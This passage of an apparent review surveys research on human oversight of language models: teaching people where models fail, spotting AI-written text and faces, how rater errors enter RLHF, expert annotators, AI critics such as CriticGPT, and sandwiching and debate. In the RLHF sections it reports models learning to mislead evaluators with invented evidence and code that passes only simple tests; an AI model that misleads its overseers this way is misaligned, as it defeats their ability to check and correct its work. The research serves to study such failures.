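Stringham and colleagues suspected that the descriptions used to teach people where a model fails were inaccurate. They tested how well several automatic methods recovered failure patterns that the researchers already knew, on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). For GPT-3.5's errors in maths exam questions, Mozannar and colleagues' method scored 2.4. A much simpler method, which gives a language model all the wrong answers and asks what they have in common, scored about 4.5. The researchers judged descriptions that score 2 too inaccurate to be useful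 for teaching. Participants may therefore have learned what they were taught and still not known where the model failed.

### Predicting failures

Another possibility is that the lessons worked but the test didn't detect their effect. Stringham and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different measure. They kept the descriptions and exam questions from the earlier study, but instead of answering each question, participants only decided whether they would use the model for it.

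Twenty people recorded whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, wouldn't use it or were uncertain, and gave their reasons. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and judged the same questions again in a new order. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail. The average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), and very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0009). The same descriptions had made no difference before, so their poor quality can't be the whole reason for that earlier failure.

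Participants without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, and those with it by 11. Stringham and colleagues take this as a sign that the lessons most help people who know least about language models. The computer scientists might also have had less room to improve. The comparison groups people by their training in computer science, so it can't show whether experts in history or anatomy would gain from a lesson about the model's errors in their own field.

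The results varied a lot between subjects:

| Type of question | Correct predictions before teaching | Correct predictions after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Matching none of the taught patterns | 0% | 63% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Predictions improved for ten types of question, got worse for four and stayed the same for one. The 20 questions covered 15 types, so each figure rests on very few questions, but a fall from 64% to 12% is too large to dismiss. The researchers think participants applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. The descriptions named nearly all the subjects on which predictions improved, which made them easy to match. For other subjects, participants had to judge whether a description applied, and they often judged wrongly.

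Knowing the subject doesn't seem to have prevented this. The participants included doctoral students who work on language models, but the group as a whole became much worse at predicting failures on questions about machine learning.

The improvement on questions that matched none of the taught patterns is odd, because participants had no description to recognise. They may have reasonably concluded that the model was safe to use wherever they hadn't learned of a weakness. But the teaching may also have changed how much they trusted the model in general. That would make their predictions better on some questions and worse on others, which is roughly what happened.

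Because everyone in the study took the lessons, there was no control group to show how much people would have improved just by thinking about the same questions a second time. Participants might also have guessed that the researchers expected their answers to change. A better design would give half the participants a general warning that the model makes mistakes, as in the two-by-two experiment described earlier, and use new questions for the second test.

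The participants were also unusual. Stringham and colleagues first tried recruiting people through Prolific, but some gave nonsensical reasons and others misunderstood the task. After rewriting the instructions, the researchers still trusted only two of six responses, so they recruited people they knew, mostly doctoral students in their field and those students' friends. People who take part as a favour probably try harder than the average employee on a training course. Even so, some participants made the right choice only 25% of the time after the lesson.

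### What to do about a predicted failure

Stringham and colleagues score people on whether they know when the model is likely to be wrong, while Mozannar and colleagues score them on whether the final answer is right. A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other, because someone can know that a model will probably get an anatomy question wrong without knowing which bone the question is about.

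How much this matters depends on how well people do without the model. Suppose someone working alone is right a share *h* of the time. Within a pattern that has error ratio *e*, the model is right 1/(1 + *e*) of the time. Ignoring the model then improves accuracy only if *h* is greater than 1/(1 + *e*), or in other words:

*e* > (1 − *h*) / *h*

People answering the exam questions alone were right 52.8% of the time, so ignoring the model would improve their accuracy only where its error ratio was above 0.89. On the traffic lights, people were right 78.5% of the time, so ignoring the model would help wherever its error ratio was above 0.27.

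On a pattern that just meets the threshold of 0.5, the model answers 67% of questions correctly. An average participant who followed the advice not to use it there would fall from 67% accuracy to about 53%, while a specialist who gets 95% right alone would rise from 67% to 95%. The lesson is equally true for both, but only the specialist benefits from it. Someone without mastery who knows that the model is weak here may reasonably use it anyway.

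These figures assume that people are as accurate within the pattern as elsewhere, and that they make no use of the model's answer. Mozannar and colleagues' method partly avoids the problem, because it recommends ignoring the AI only where people do better without it. But there were probably few such areas among the exam questions, which would explain why the lessons made no difference there even if participants had learned them perfectly.

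Mastery therefore matters more after the prediction than before it. Stringham and colleagues' participants may have become better at choosing what to check, but they never saw the model's answers, so the study doesn't show whether they could have recognised an error in one.

Predicting a failure can still be useful to someone who can't correct it, as long as they can pass the question on. Marvin's workers could press a button to get the right answer, and the closest equivalent in a hospital is asking a specialist. A junior doctor who had learned where a model tends to fail could send those cases to the specialist and accept the model's answers on the rest. The hospital would still need the specialist, but for fewer hours.

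### Familiarity with AI text and faces

Neither of these teaching studies compared people who had mastered a subject with people who hadn't. Two other studies come closer to comparing skill with familiarity, although the task in both was to detect whether AI had made something.

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers, all self-described native English speakers, to read non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half of the articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. A language model wrote the other half, each with the same title and subtitle as one of the published articles.

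Four of the nine participants never used language models, or used them only for things other than writing. They recognised 57% of the AI articles but also labelled about half of the human ones as AI, so they did little better than chance. Their average confidence was still 4 out of 5. The other five often used language models to write or edit. They recognised 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled less than 5% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of the study's 300 articles.

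Nobody had trained the more experienced readers or told them which answers were right. They had apparently learned what AI writing looks like just from working with it. In their explanations, they mentioned words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", as well as predictable structures and vaguely optimistic endings. Many of the less experienced readers' theories were wrong. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, and expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when in fact machines write more grammatically.

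So reading and writing English well wasn't enough. But the study can't fully separate familiarity with AI from skill at writing, because the five successful readers used AI for work such as editing and copywriting. An experienced editor who had never used a language model might have done well too. The sample is also tiny, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of one reader who had already done almost perfectly. They later turned the five readers' explanations into a written guide and gave it to AI models, with mixed results. Giving the guide to the four less experienced readers would have shown whether people can gain familiarity with AI from written instructions.

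Faces allow a clearer comparison, because some people, whom psychologists call super-recognisers, are exceptionally good at recognising them. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared super-recognisers with people of ordinary ability, and tested the effect of brief training in the flaws that image-generating software leaves in a face. This is nearly the two-by-two design, with skill at recognising faces in place of domain mastery. According to the University of Reading's *Five minutes of training could help you spot fake AI faces*, the training helped both groups equally.

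The equal gains are a little surprising because the two kinds of knowledge multiplied in the simple model of checking, but here their effects seem to have added up. The university suggests that super-recognisers may use different clues from other people, rather than just being better at spotting the software's flaws. If so, the training taught both groups something new, which the super-recognisers' natural skill had not given them.

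Gray and colleagues point out that other attempts to train people to spot AI faces have had mixed results. The University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* describes one of the more successful attempts, a separate study. All its participants improved after the researchers told them about a few differences, such as that AI faces tend to look less emotional. Super-recognisers did slightly better than the others. The researchers say they had begun to get a feel for AI faces themselves just from working with the images, much like the freelancers did with AI text.

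However, recognising that an AI wrote something doesn't show whether it contains errors. An article can be full of "crucial" and "testament" and still get every fact right. An overseer usually already knows that an AI wrote the report and has to find out whether it is true. Recognising the style of the sentence about the "basilar ganglia" would not have helped anyone see that the body part doesn't exist.

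Style is also much easier to learn than factual errors, because nearly every AI article has some of it and people who use a language model daily see thousands of examples. Factual errors are less common, and a reader who misses one usually doesn't find out. These studies show that people can learn a model's habits, and that people skilled with words or faces don't automatically know them. They don't show that people learn a model's mistakes the same way.

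### How long the lesson lasts

Models fail in different ways, so what people learn about one model's failures may stop being true when the model changes. When the researchers in the text study replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the five successful readers went from recognising 97% of the AI articles to 80%, and from mistaking none of the human articles for AI to mistaking 30%. This reader had never used Claude and relied heavily on a mental list of words that AI overuses, but Claude overused different words. Three others who hadn't used Claude either still recognised at least 96.7% of its articles.

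OpenAI then released o1-pro, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Four of the five readers still detected its articles well. The fifth recognised only 17% of o1-pro's articles as AI-written, because this reader took informal language as a sign of a human writer. When the researchers asked o1-pro to write more like a human, the same reader recognised none. Knowledge based on a single clue seems especially fragile, which is a reason to teach overseers several signs of an error.

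Current models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, which matters to anyone checking facts. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this with a test of factual questions. Of the questions a model doesn't get right, it calculates the percentage that the model answered wrongly rather than declined to answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in October 2026 this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

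The rate of guessing can change between versions of the same model. Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon's successor, answered 58% of the questions correctly, compared with Argon's 48%. But it guessed on 11% of the questions it didn't get right, up from Argon's 4%. Carbon therefore gave wrong answers to nearly 5% of all the questions (11% of 42%), more than twice Argon's rate of about 2% (4% of 52%).

The share of a model's given answers that are wrong is more useful to an overseer, and it is about 4% for Argon and 7% for Carbon. A model that knew as much as Carbon but guessed as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra would be wrong in about 30% of the answers it gave. Someone who had learned from Argon that answers are nearly always right would miss many errors after switching to such a model. The test overstates the danger in everyday use, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removes questions that have become too easy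 for the models. An overseer would also need to know which subjects a model guesses on, and these rates show only how often it guesses.

An update can also introduce a new kind of error. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of questions about computer code because it was more likely to leave out important facts. An overseer who had learned to look for false statements in the older model's answers could check every sentence from the new one and miss these omissions.

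New model versions now arrive quickly. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). An organisation could keep one version for longer or rerun the teaching procedure for each new one. Software can do the grouping and describing, but someone still has to supply questions with known answers, check the descriptions and find time for staff to learn them.

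Overseers may need more than one lesson even for a single version of a model. Users can choose how much effort Gemini 4 Neon puts into a task, and on one test involving visual reasoning it scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at the next level up. If that difference isn't chance, an overseer who assumed that more effort always means fewer errors would check the higher-effort answers less carefully, even though more of them were wrong.

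## Studies of the people who rate and correct model outputs

Annotators have to keep up with a model's updates, and their ratings also help produce those updates. The next version should make the kinds of errors they notice less often, but it may make the kinds they overlook just as often, or more.

### How a rater's mistake gets into a model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts. People chose the better of two summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their choices by scoring each summary. An algorithm then adjusted the summarising model to raise its scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier writing.

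If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))). Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. It doesn't check whether an answer is true. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer with an invented statistic to an honest answer without one. The best-fitting reward model then scores the answer with the invented statistic higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

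The algorithm looks for the model with the highest average value of

score − β × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If *q* is the share of raters who prefer the wrong answer, the exact solution is

new odds of the wrong answer = old odds × (*q* / (1 − *q*))^(1/β)

Suppose β is 0.5 and the model originally gave the invented statistic 20% of the time and the honest answer 80%. The old odds of the invented statistic are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With *q* = 0.7, the new odds are 0.25 × (0.7/0.3)² = 1.36, so the model now gives the invented statistic 58% of the time.

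| Raters who prefer the wrong answer | Wrong answers before training | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 20% | 58% |

These numbers are invented, and real training stops short of the exact solution. In the middle row, raters can't tell that the statistic is false and have no preference for statistics, so they split evenly and training neither encourages nor discourages the error. Training rewards an error that raters miss only if it comes with something they like, such as an impressive number.

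Raters' random mistakes do less harm than mistakes they share. A rater who sometimes clicks at random pulls the measured preference between two outputs towards 50%, which slows the model's learning but doesn't reverse it. Collecting more ratings helps cancel out these mistakes. When Stiennon and colleagues used the majority choice of three raters instead of one rater's choice, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. But if most raters make the same mistake, a majority vote makes that mistake more likely to reach the model.

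RLHF can also introduce flaws that no rater wanted. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6% of the time, because it favoured long summaries. In the same study, pushing a model too hard towards high scores from the reward model eventually made people like its summaries less.

### How developers chose and trained early annotators

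In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), annotators and researchers agreed on the best of four summaries only 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The models learned to write summaries that the annotators thought were good but the researchers thought were fairly poor.

Stiennon and colleagues therefore put much more work into training annotators. They first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few annotators and wrote instructions. New annotators then did a paid trial, during which they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After the trial, the researchers answered annotators' questions in a chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed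 the weakest performers. Annotators trained this way agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

Most of this training taught annotators the researchers' standards. Domain mastery was hardly relevant, since two-thirds of the posts were about relationships. Annotators also had to write down what they thought a summary meant before they read the post, which exposed ambiguities they might not have noticed once they knew what the summary was supposed to say. This helped them find errors without teaching them anything about the subject or the model.

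For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They selected people who agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were best, who answered sensitive questions well, and who felt able to recognise sensitive speech for a wide range of groups. None of these criteria directly tested whether a candidate could catch a false statement. The researchers also told the contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling the training data, so the contractors might knowingly have preferred a useful answer that contained an error.

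InstructGPT made up facts less often than GPT-3, the model it started from, on tasks such as summarising a text the user supplied. Raters can check a summary by reading the text, which may be why RLHF helped there. The model also did slightly better on a general test of truthfulness, so imperfect raters don't always make a model less accurate.

The screening may not have changed much. A second group of contractors, who were not screened, had similar preferences and agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. But two groups can have similar preferences because they overlook the same errors.

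Later projects used similar tests. For *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a family of models from Meta, candidates had to agree with the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. Raters for *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, qualified by getting at least nine out of ten comparisons right. But the developers had chosen pairs of answers that were easy to tell apart, so the comparisons tested attention better than skill at finding subtle errors. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria for screening. Less is known about how the leading companies choose annotators now. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers train their models, found no information on this for GPT-4 or OpenAI's follow-up work.

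Choosing annotators who agree with the researchers can exclude people who catch errors the researchers missed. If a nurse rejects an answer because it gives a dangerous dose, but the researchers thought the answer was fine, the rejection lowers the nurse's score. The people selected this way know what the researchers know, so they will probably miss the same errors.

### Errors in a confident tone

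A confident tone might make a false answer more attractive. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* with five language models, which summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers from Prolific, who were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked errors in the outputs. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

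| Tone of the answers | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in authoritative answers, where the authors found the most. They reported an error rate of 2.2% for these answers, while the authors found 24.6%. At face value, the crowdworkers caught at most 9% of the errors in authoritative answers and at most 57% of those in cautious ones. The authors' percentages are rough because the 300 answers included only about 60 in each of five styles, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be chance.

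The crowdworkers were reading the answers. In a related experiment, when the researchers swapped in an answer to an unrelated question, the annotators rated it lower more than 97% of the time. They may not have looked up many facts, though, since the job paid 60 pence per pair of answers checked.

Domain mastery probably doesn't explain why the authors found more errors, since they are AI researchers and one of the prompts asked how to make sloe gin. They probably took more time. They also knew more about how language models fail and what the experiment was about, and the study can't separate the effects of these advantages.

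In another experiment, one group of annotators checked each answer for errors such as repetition, contradiction and false statements before giving it an overall score, while another group gave only an overall score. The first group's overall scores were more closely related to the listed errors, so a checklist can change what annotators care about. The crowdworkers in the table also had a checklist, but it didn't specify which facts to look up, and they still weren't good at finding false statements.

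Answers that sounded more assertive got higher overall scores (the correlation was 0.68), while a factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal to answer. Developers who train a model on such scores would therefore tend to reward confidence. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, the one model trained with the full RLHF procedure, sounded more confident than a model from Cohere when both got the same quality score. They call this finding preliminary because the two models differed in other ways.

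### When training defeats the raters' checks

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people could evaluate a model before and after RLHF. For one task, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. The model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (roughly 4,000 words) and argued for its answer, and the reader had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

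The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgments of answers to this kind of question, and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose two because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

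| Wrong answers that people accepted | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved of the models' answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The evaluators weren't trying less hard, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers instead rewarded answers for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem came from rewarding what looked right to people rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

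The trained models' wrong answers differed from those of the original models. In the reading task, the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which readers noticed. After RLHF, it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In the programming task, evaluators often first looked for code that fails in unusual cases, such as by reading past the end of a list. The original model made such errors and usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model made fewer of them, but its code was harder to read, and an incorrect program could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

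Training can therefore remove the failures that raters know about and leave the ones they don't. This isn't always bad. Suppose, for example, that raters catch 80% of the errors they know to look for and 10% of all others.

| Per 100 outputs | Errors raters look for | Other errors | Share of errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 | 45% | 11 |
| After training, other errors unchanged | 2 | 10 | 22% | 9.4 |
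| After training, other errors more common | 2 | 18 | 17% | 16.6 |

In the second row, the raters seem to have become much worse at catching errors, but fewer errors get past them because the model makes fewer. In the third row, the model is no more accurate than before, but more of its errors are ones that raters miss. The results of Wen and colleagues look more like the third row.

In both cases, what the raters knew about the model's failures became less useful because it had been used to train the model. They may be falsely reassured when they find none of the familiar errors. Finding the trained model's remaining errors requires a method that doesn't depend on the same raters, such as running programs through a much larger set of tests.

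Those experiments used small, old models and tight time limits. The researchers didn't vary how much the evaluators knew, so better programmers might have caught the errors. To test whether knowing how a model tends to fail helps evaluators, researchers could tell a random half of them that the model tends to invent quotations and to write programs that pass only simple tests, and give the rest only a general warning.

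### Expert and non-expert annotators

One remedy might be to hire annotators who know more. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) discusses several comparisons of experts and crowdworkers in its argument about how to label data for AI in education. In one, Nahum and colleagues (2024) had people make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a text was consistent with the facts, and measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more than by chance and 1 if they always agree.

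| Who judged | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.074 |
| Experts, working separately | 0.486 |
| Experts, after discussing their disagreements | 0.851 |
| GPT-4, asked with different prompts | 0.706 |

The experts agreed with each other much more than the crowdworkers did, but only moderately before discussion. Their score of 0.851 after discussion isn't a fair comparison, since the crowdworkers had no such discussion. The experts reviewed examples on which AI models had disagreed with the original label, and these were probably harder than average. "Expert" here meant someone familiar with the task and its guidelines, so the result suggests that knowing the task makes annotators more consistent, but provides little evidence about mastery of a subject like medicine or law.

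Raters can agree and still be wrong. A model that makes the same mistake however the question is worded would get a high kappa, and so would a group of people who share a misconception. Thomas and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2024) found that high agreement can hide poor judgement, particularly when annotators share biases or lack knowledge of the subject. The 2024 study instead compared each annotator's labels with expert labels, and used traits such as education and familiarity with the subject to predict who would be reliable.

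Annotators can also improve without learning anything new. Henkel and Hills (2023), also cited in *Beyond Agreement*, asked people to judge pupils' short answers about a text. When people chose the better of two answers instead of grading each one, accuracy rose by 13% and the annotators became more consistent. RLHF works by comparison, so it should have the same advantage. But a comparison can't teach a model to avoid an error that both answers contain.

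These studies compare experts with other people, and none of them separates mastery of the subject from knowledge of how a model fails.

Writing scoring guides, often called rubrics, which tell annotators what to reward and penalise, may require both subject expertise and knowledge of how models fail. A specialist can list what a good answer needs, but may not be able to list the errors a model is likely to make without having seen its output. In early RLHF work, Stiennon and colleagues wrote their instructions after comparing many summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues kept changing theirs as they learned what they wanted to measure. This is weak evidence that rubric writers need to see a model's mistakes, because both teams were also still working out what they meant by a good answer. A proper test would have specialists write one rubric before seeing any of the model's errors and another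 afterwards, then compare how many planted errors annotators catch with each.

### Labels suggested by an AI

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 350 annotators to study how an AI's suggestions affect the labels people choose. Most of them read quotes from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, and marked which themes each quote mentioned, such as mistrust or pressure from family. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators worked without AI suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

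When annotators worked without suggestions from GPT-4, their group decisions included only 40% of the labels it would have suggested. When they saw the suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%. They also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. Their scores on simple questions testing their understanding didn't change significantly, and they weren't any faster.

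Automation bias may explain part of this, but nobody can say how many of the accepted labels were wrong, because the themes are open to interpretation and GPT-4 may have identified some that people had missed. The change still matters to users of the labels. Annotators marked only 4 quotes as being about basing decisions on data when they had no suggestions and 19 when they did, which would give a health department a different idea of why people got vaccinated.

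The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels against the human ones using F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both cases. A developer who tested a model against labels made with its suggestions might conclude that it needed little human checking.

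Annotators also agreed more often. When the form highlighted GPT-4's labels, all five annotators chose 38% of them, compared with 8% when people worked alone. A project that judged annotators by how often they agree would count this as better work, even if they had all accepted the same mistake.

The annotators were crowdworkers with no special knowledge of the communities in the conversations. Schroeder and colleagues propose testing whether specialists would be more willing to reject the suggestions.

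### AI-written critiques

An AI can also help annotators by criticising an answer instead of suggesting a label. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a model to point out flaws in summaries. To test it, they had annotators write summaries with a flaw that would be hard to notice. Other annotators then looked for flaws, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. These annotators found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the critiques.

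The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted annotators' criticisms to be valid, compared with 73% for annotators who worked alone, so the assisted annotators weren't just accepting whatever the model wrote. But annotators still missed more than half of the intended flaws.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, and other contractors from the group that helped to train ChatGPT tried to find them. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than they did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone, and reported fewer imaginary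 bugs than CriticGPT alone.

A critique can give an annotator both knowledge of the subject and knowledge of how models fail. For example, a user asked ChatGPT for code that opens files only inside a certain folder, and the code checked whether the file's path began with the folder's name. CriticGPT quoted this line and explained that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name. A security expert who had skimmed past the line would need only to have it pointed out, while a programmer who had read it and thought it was fine would need the explanation.

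McAleese and colleagues read the reviews to find out why the contractors had missed bugs. They thought the main reason was that the reviews were too short, followed by missing knowledge (of a particular Python library, for example) and then by the difficulty of the bugs. If they are right, much of CriticGPT's value came from pointing to places the contractors hadn't examined properly. The summary critic probably helped in the same way, because it had learned from criticisms written by the same group of annotators. It couldn't have learned much from them that none of them knew, though it may have passed one annotator's knowledge on to another.

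CriticGPT also found problems in answers that human annotators had called flawless. Second annotators who read its criticism of such an answer lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time, compared with 6% for those who saw no critique. This difference overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgement, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some of the gain came from choosing which answers to reread, and knowing how models tend to fail also helps people make that choice.

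Researchers could separate the benefit of pointing to an error from the benefit of explaining it by showing some annotators only the lines that CriticGPT quotes and others the full critique. If the quoted lines alone produced most of the benefit, the annotators already knew the subject well enough. Researchers could then remove the critiques and see whether the annotators had learned where to look. Neither study tested this, so it isn't known whether people learn anything lasting from critiques.

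Annotators still need enough mastery to tell a real bug from an imaginary one. Newer models should make better critics, but a critic trained on annotators' ratings has the same weakness as any other model trained that way, since a convincing false criticism may earn a high rating. McAleese and colleagues reduced this risk by having contractors insert a bug into code and then rate critiques of that code. A contractor who knows where the bug is can tell whether a critique found it without searching the code. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. The method also helped with errors that nobody had planted. When the code contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred reviews by CriticGPT, the critic trained this way, to human ones in 63% of cases. But contractors can insert only the kinds of bugs they think of, so a critic may get little practice with mistakes that only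 a model would make.

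## Scalable oversight experiments

CriticGPT's users still had to know enough programming to tell a real bug from an imaginary one. Scalable oversight researchers start with overseers who don't know enough and ask whether a better method of questioning the model can make up for it.

### Sandwiching

To test an oversight method, researchers need a model that is better at a task than its overseer, and someone else who can tell whether the oversight worked. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an arrangement called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable results from the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts then grade the results.

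For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both good research and online nonsense. They could ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that stay the same. Doctors would then check the advice, and if too much of it was bad, the non-experts would try another method. The aim is to find a method reliable enough to work the first time, with no doctor to check the advice.

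Bowman and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version of this experiment. One group answered MMLU exam questions. The other answered questions about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but had only five minutes per question. Both groups could chat with an AI assistant that was often wrong. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The researchers graded the responses against published answers instead of bringing in experts.

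| Share of questions answered correctly | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote among people with the assistant, weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with unlimited time (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

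People who used the assistant did much better than they or the assistant did alone, but fell well short of the experts. The results cover only four people per task because the researchers left out a fifth from each group who scored far higher than the others without help (84% and 89%). They did this because sandwiching requires overseers who know less than the model, but they acknowledge that excluding them also made it harder to see cases in which the assistant doesn't help.

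### What participants learned about the assistant

In their notes on the assistant, the participants described how it tended to fail. They learned to trust it on historical facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. One wrote that it could do calculus "despite being subpar with arithmetic", a combination a teacher would hardly expect in a student. It also gave in too easily, so a participant who misunderstood a question could talk it into the same misunderstanding. It was more reliable about what happened in the stories than about what they meant, where it tended to make things up.

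Participants also used what they had noticed to check the assistant's answers. Some turned each option in an exam question into a separate true-or-false question and reset the assistant after each one, to see whether it would contradict itself. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and searched the text for it. These checks can miss errors, because an assistant can give the same wrong answer every time or quote a real passage that doesn't support its claim.

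It is less clear that these discoveries made anyone more accurate. Participants saw the right answer after each question, but the questions were so varied that one answer rarely helped with the next. Improvement with practice would therefore suggest they had learned something about the assistant or how to question it. Five of the eight improved between the first and second halves of their work with it, but the average gain was only 0.7%.

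The experiment could easily have missed a larger benefit. Each half contained only 400 answers in total, so the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Participants may also have learned most of what they needed in the first few questions, and the instructions had already warned them about some of the assistant's habits. A group without those warnings would have shown how much they helped.

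Time limits may also have kept participants from using what they knew. They reset the assistant about twice per question on the untimed exam questions, but only about once every ten questions on the timed story questions.

Participants also did not reliably know when they had been misled. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the exam questions, but was right on only 81% of them. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they didn't know the subject well enough to doubt it.

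### Debate and consultancy

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the overseer had to think of the right questions to ask. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving that job to a second AI. In a debate, the two systems take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Each system tries to win, so it has a reason to point out the other's errors.

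*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes a small version of debate played by people. Two debaters see a photograph of a dog, but the judge doesn't. One debater says it shows a dog and the other says it shows a cat. They can draw rectangles to show where they claim an ear or a paw is, and at the end each can reveal a single pixel. If the dishonest debater says a floppy ear is pointed, the honest one can ask what lies just beside it and keep narrowing the disagreement until one pixel settles it. The judge has to follow the argument and check that pixel, but doesn't need to see the whole photograph. In informal games, the honest debater usually won.

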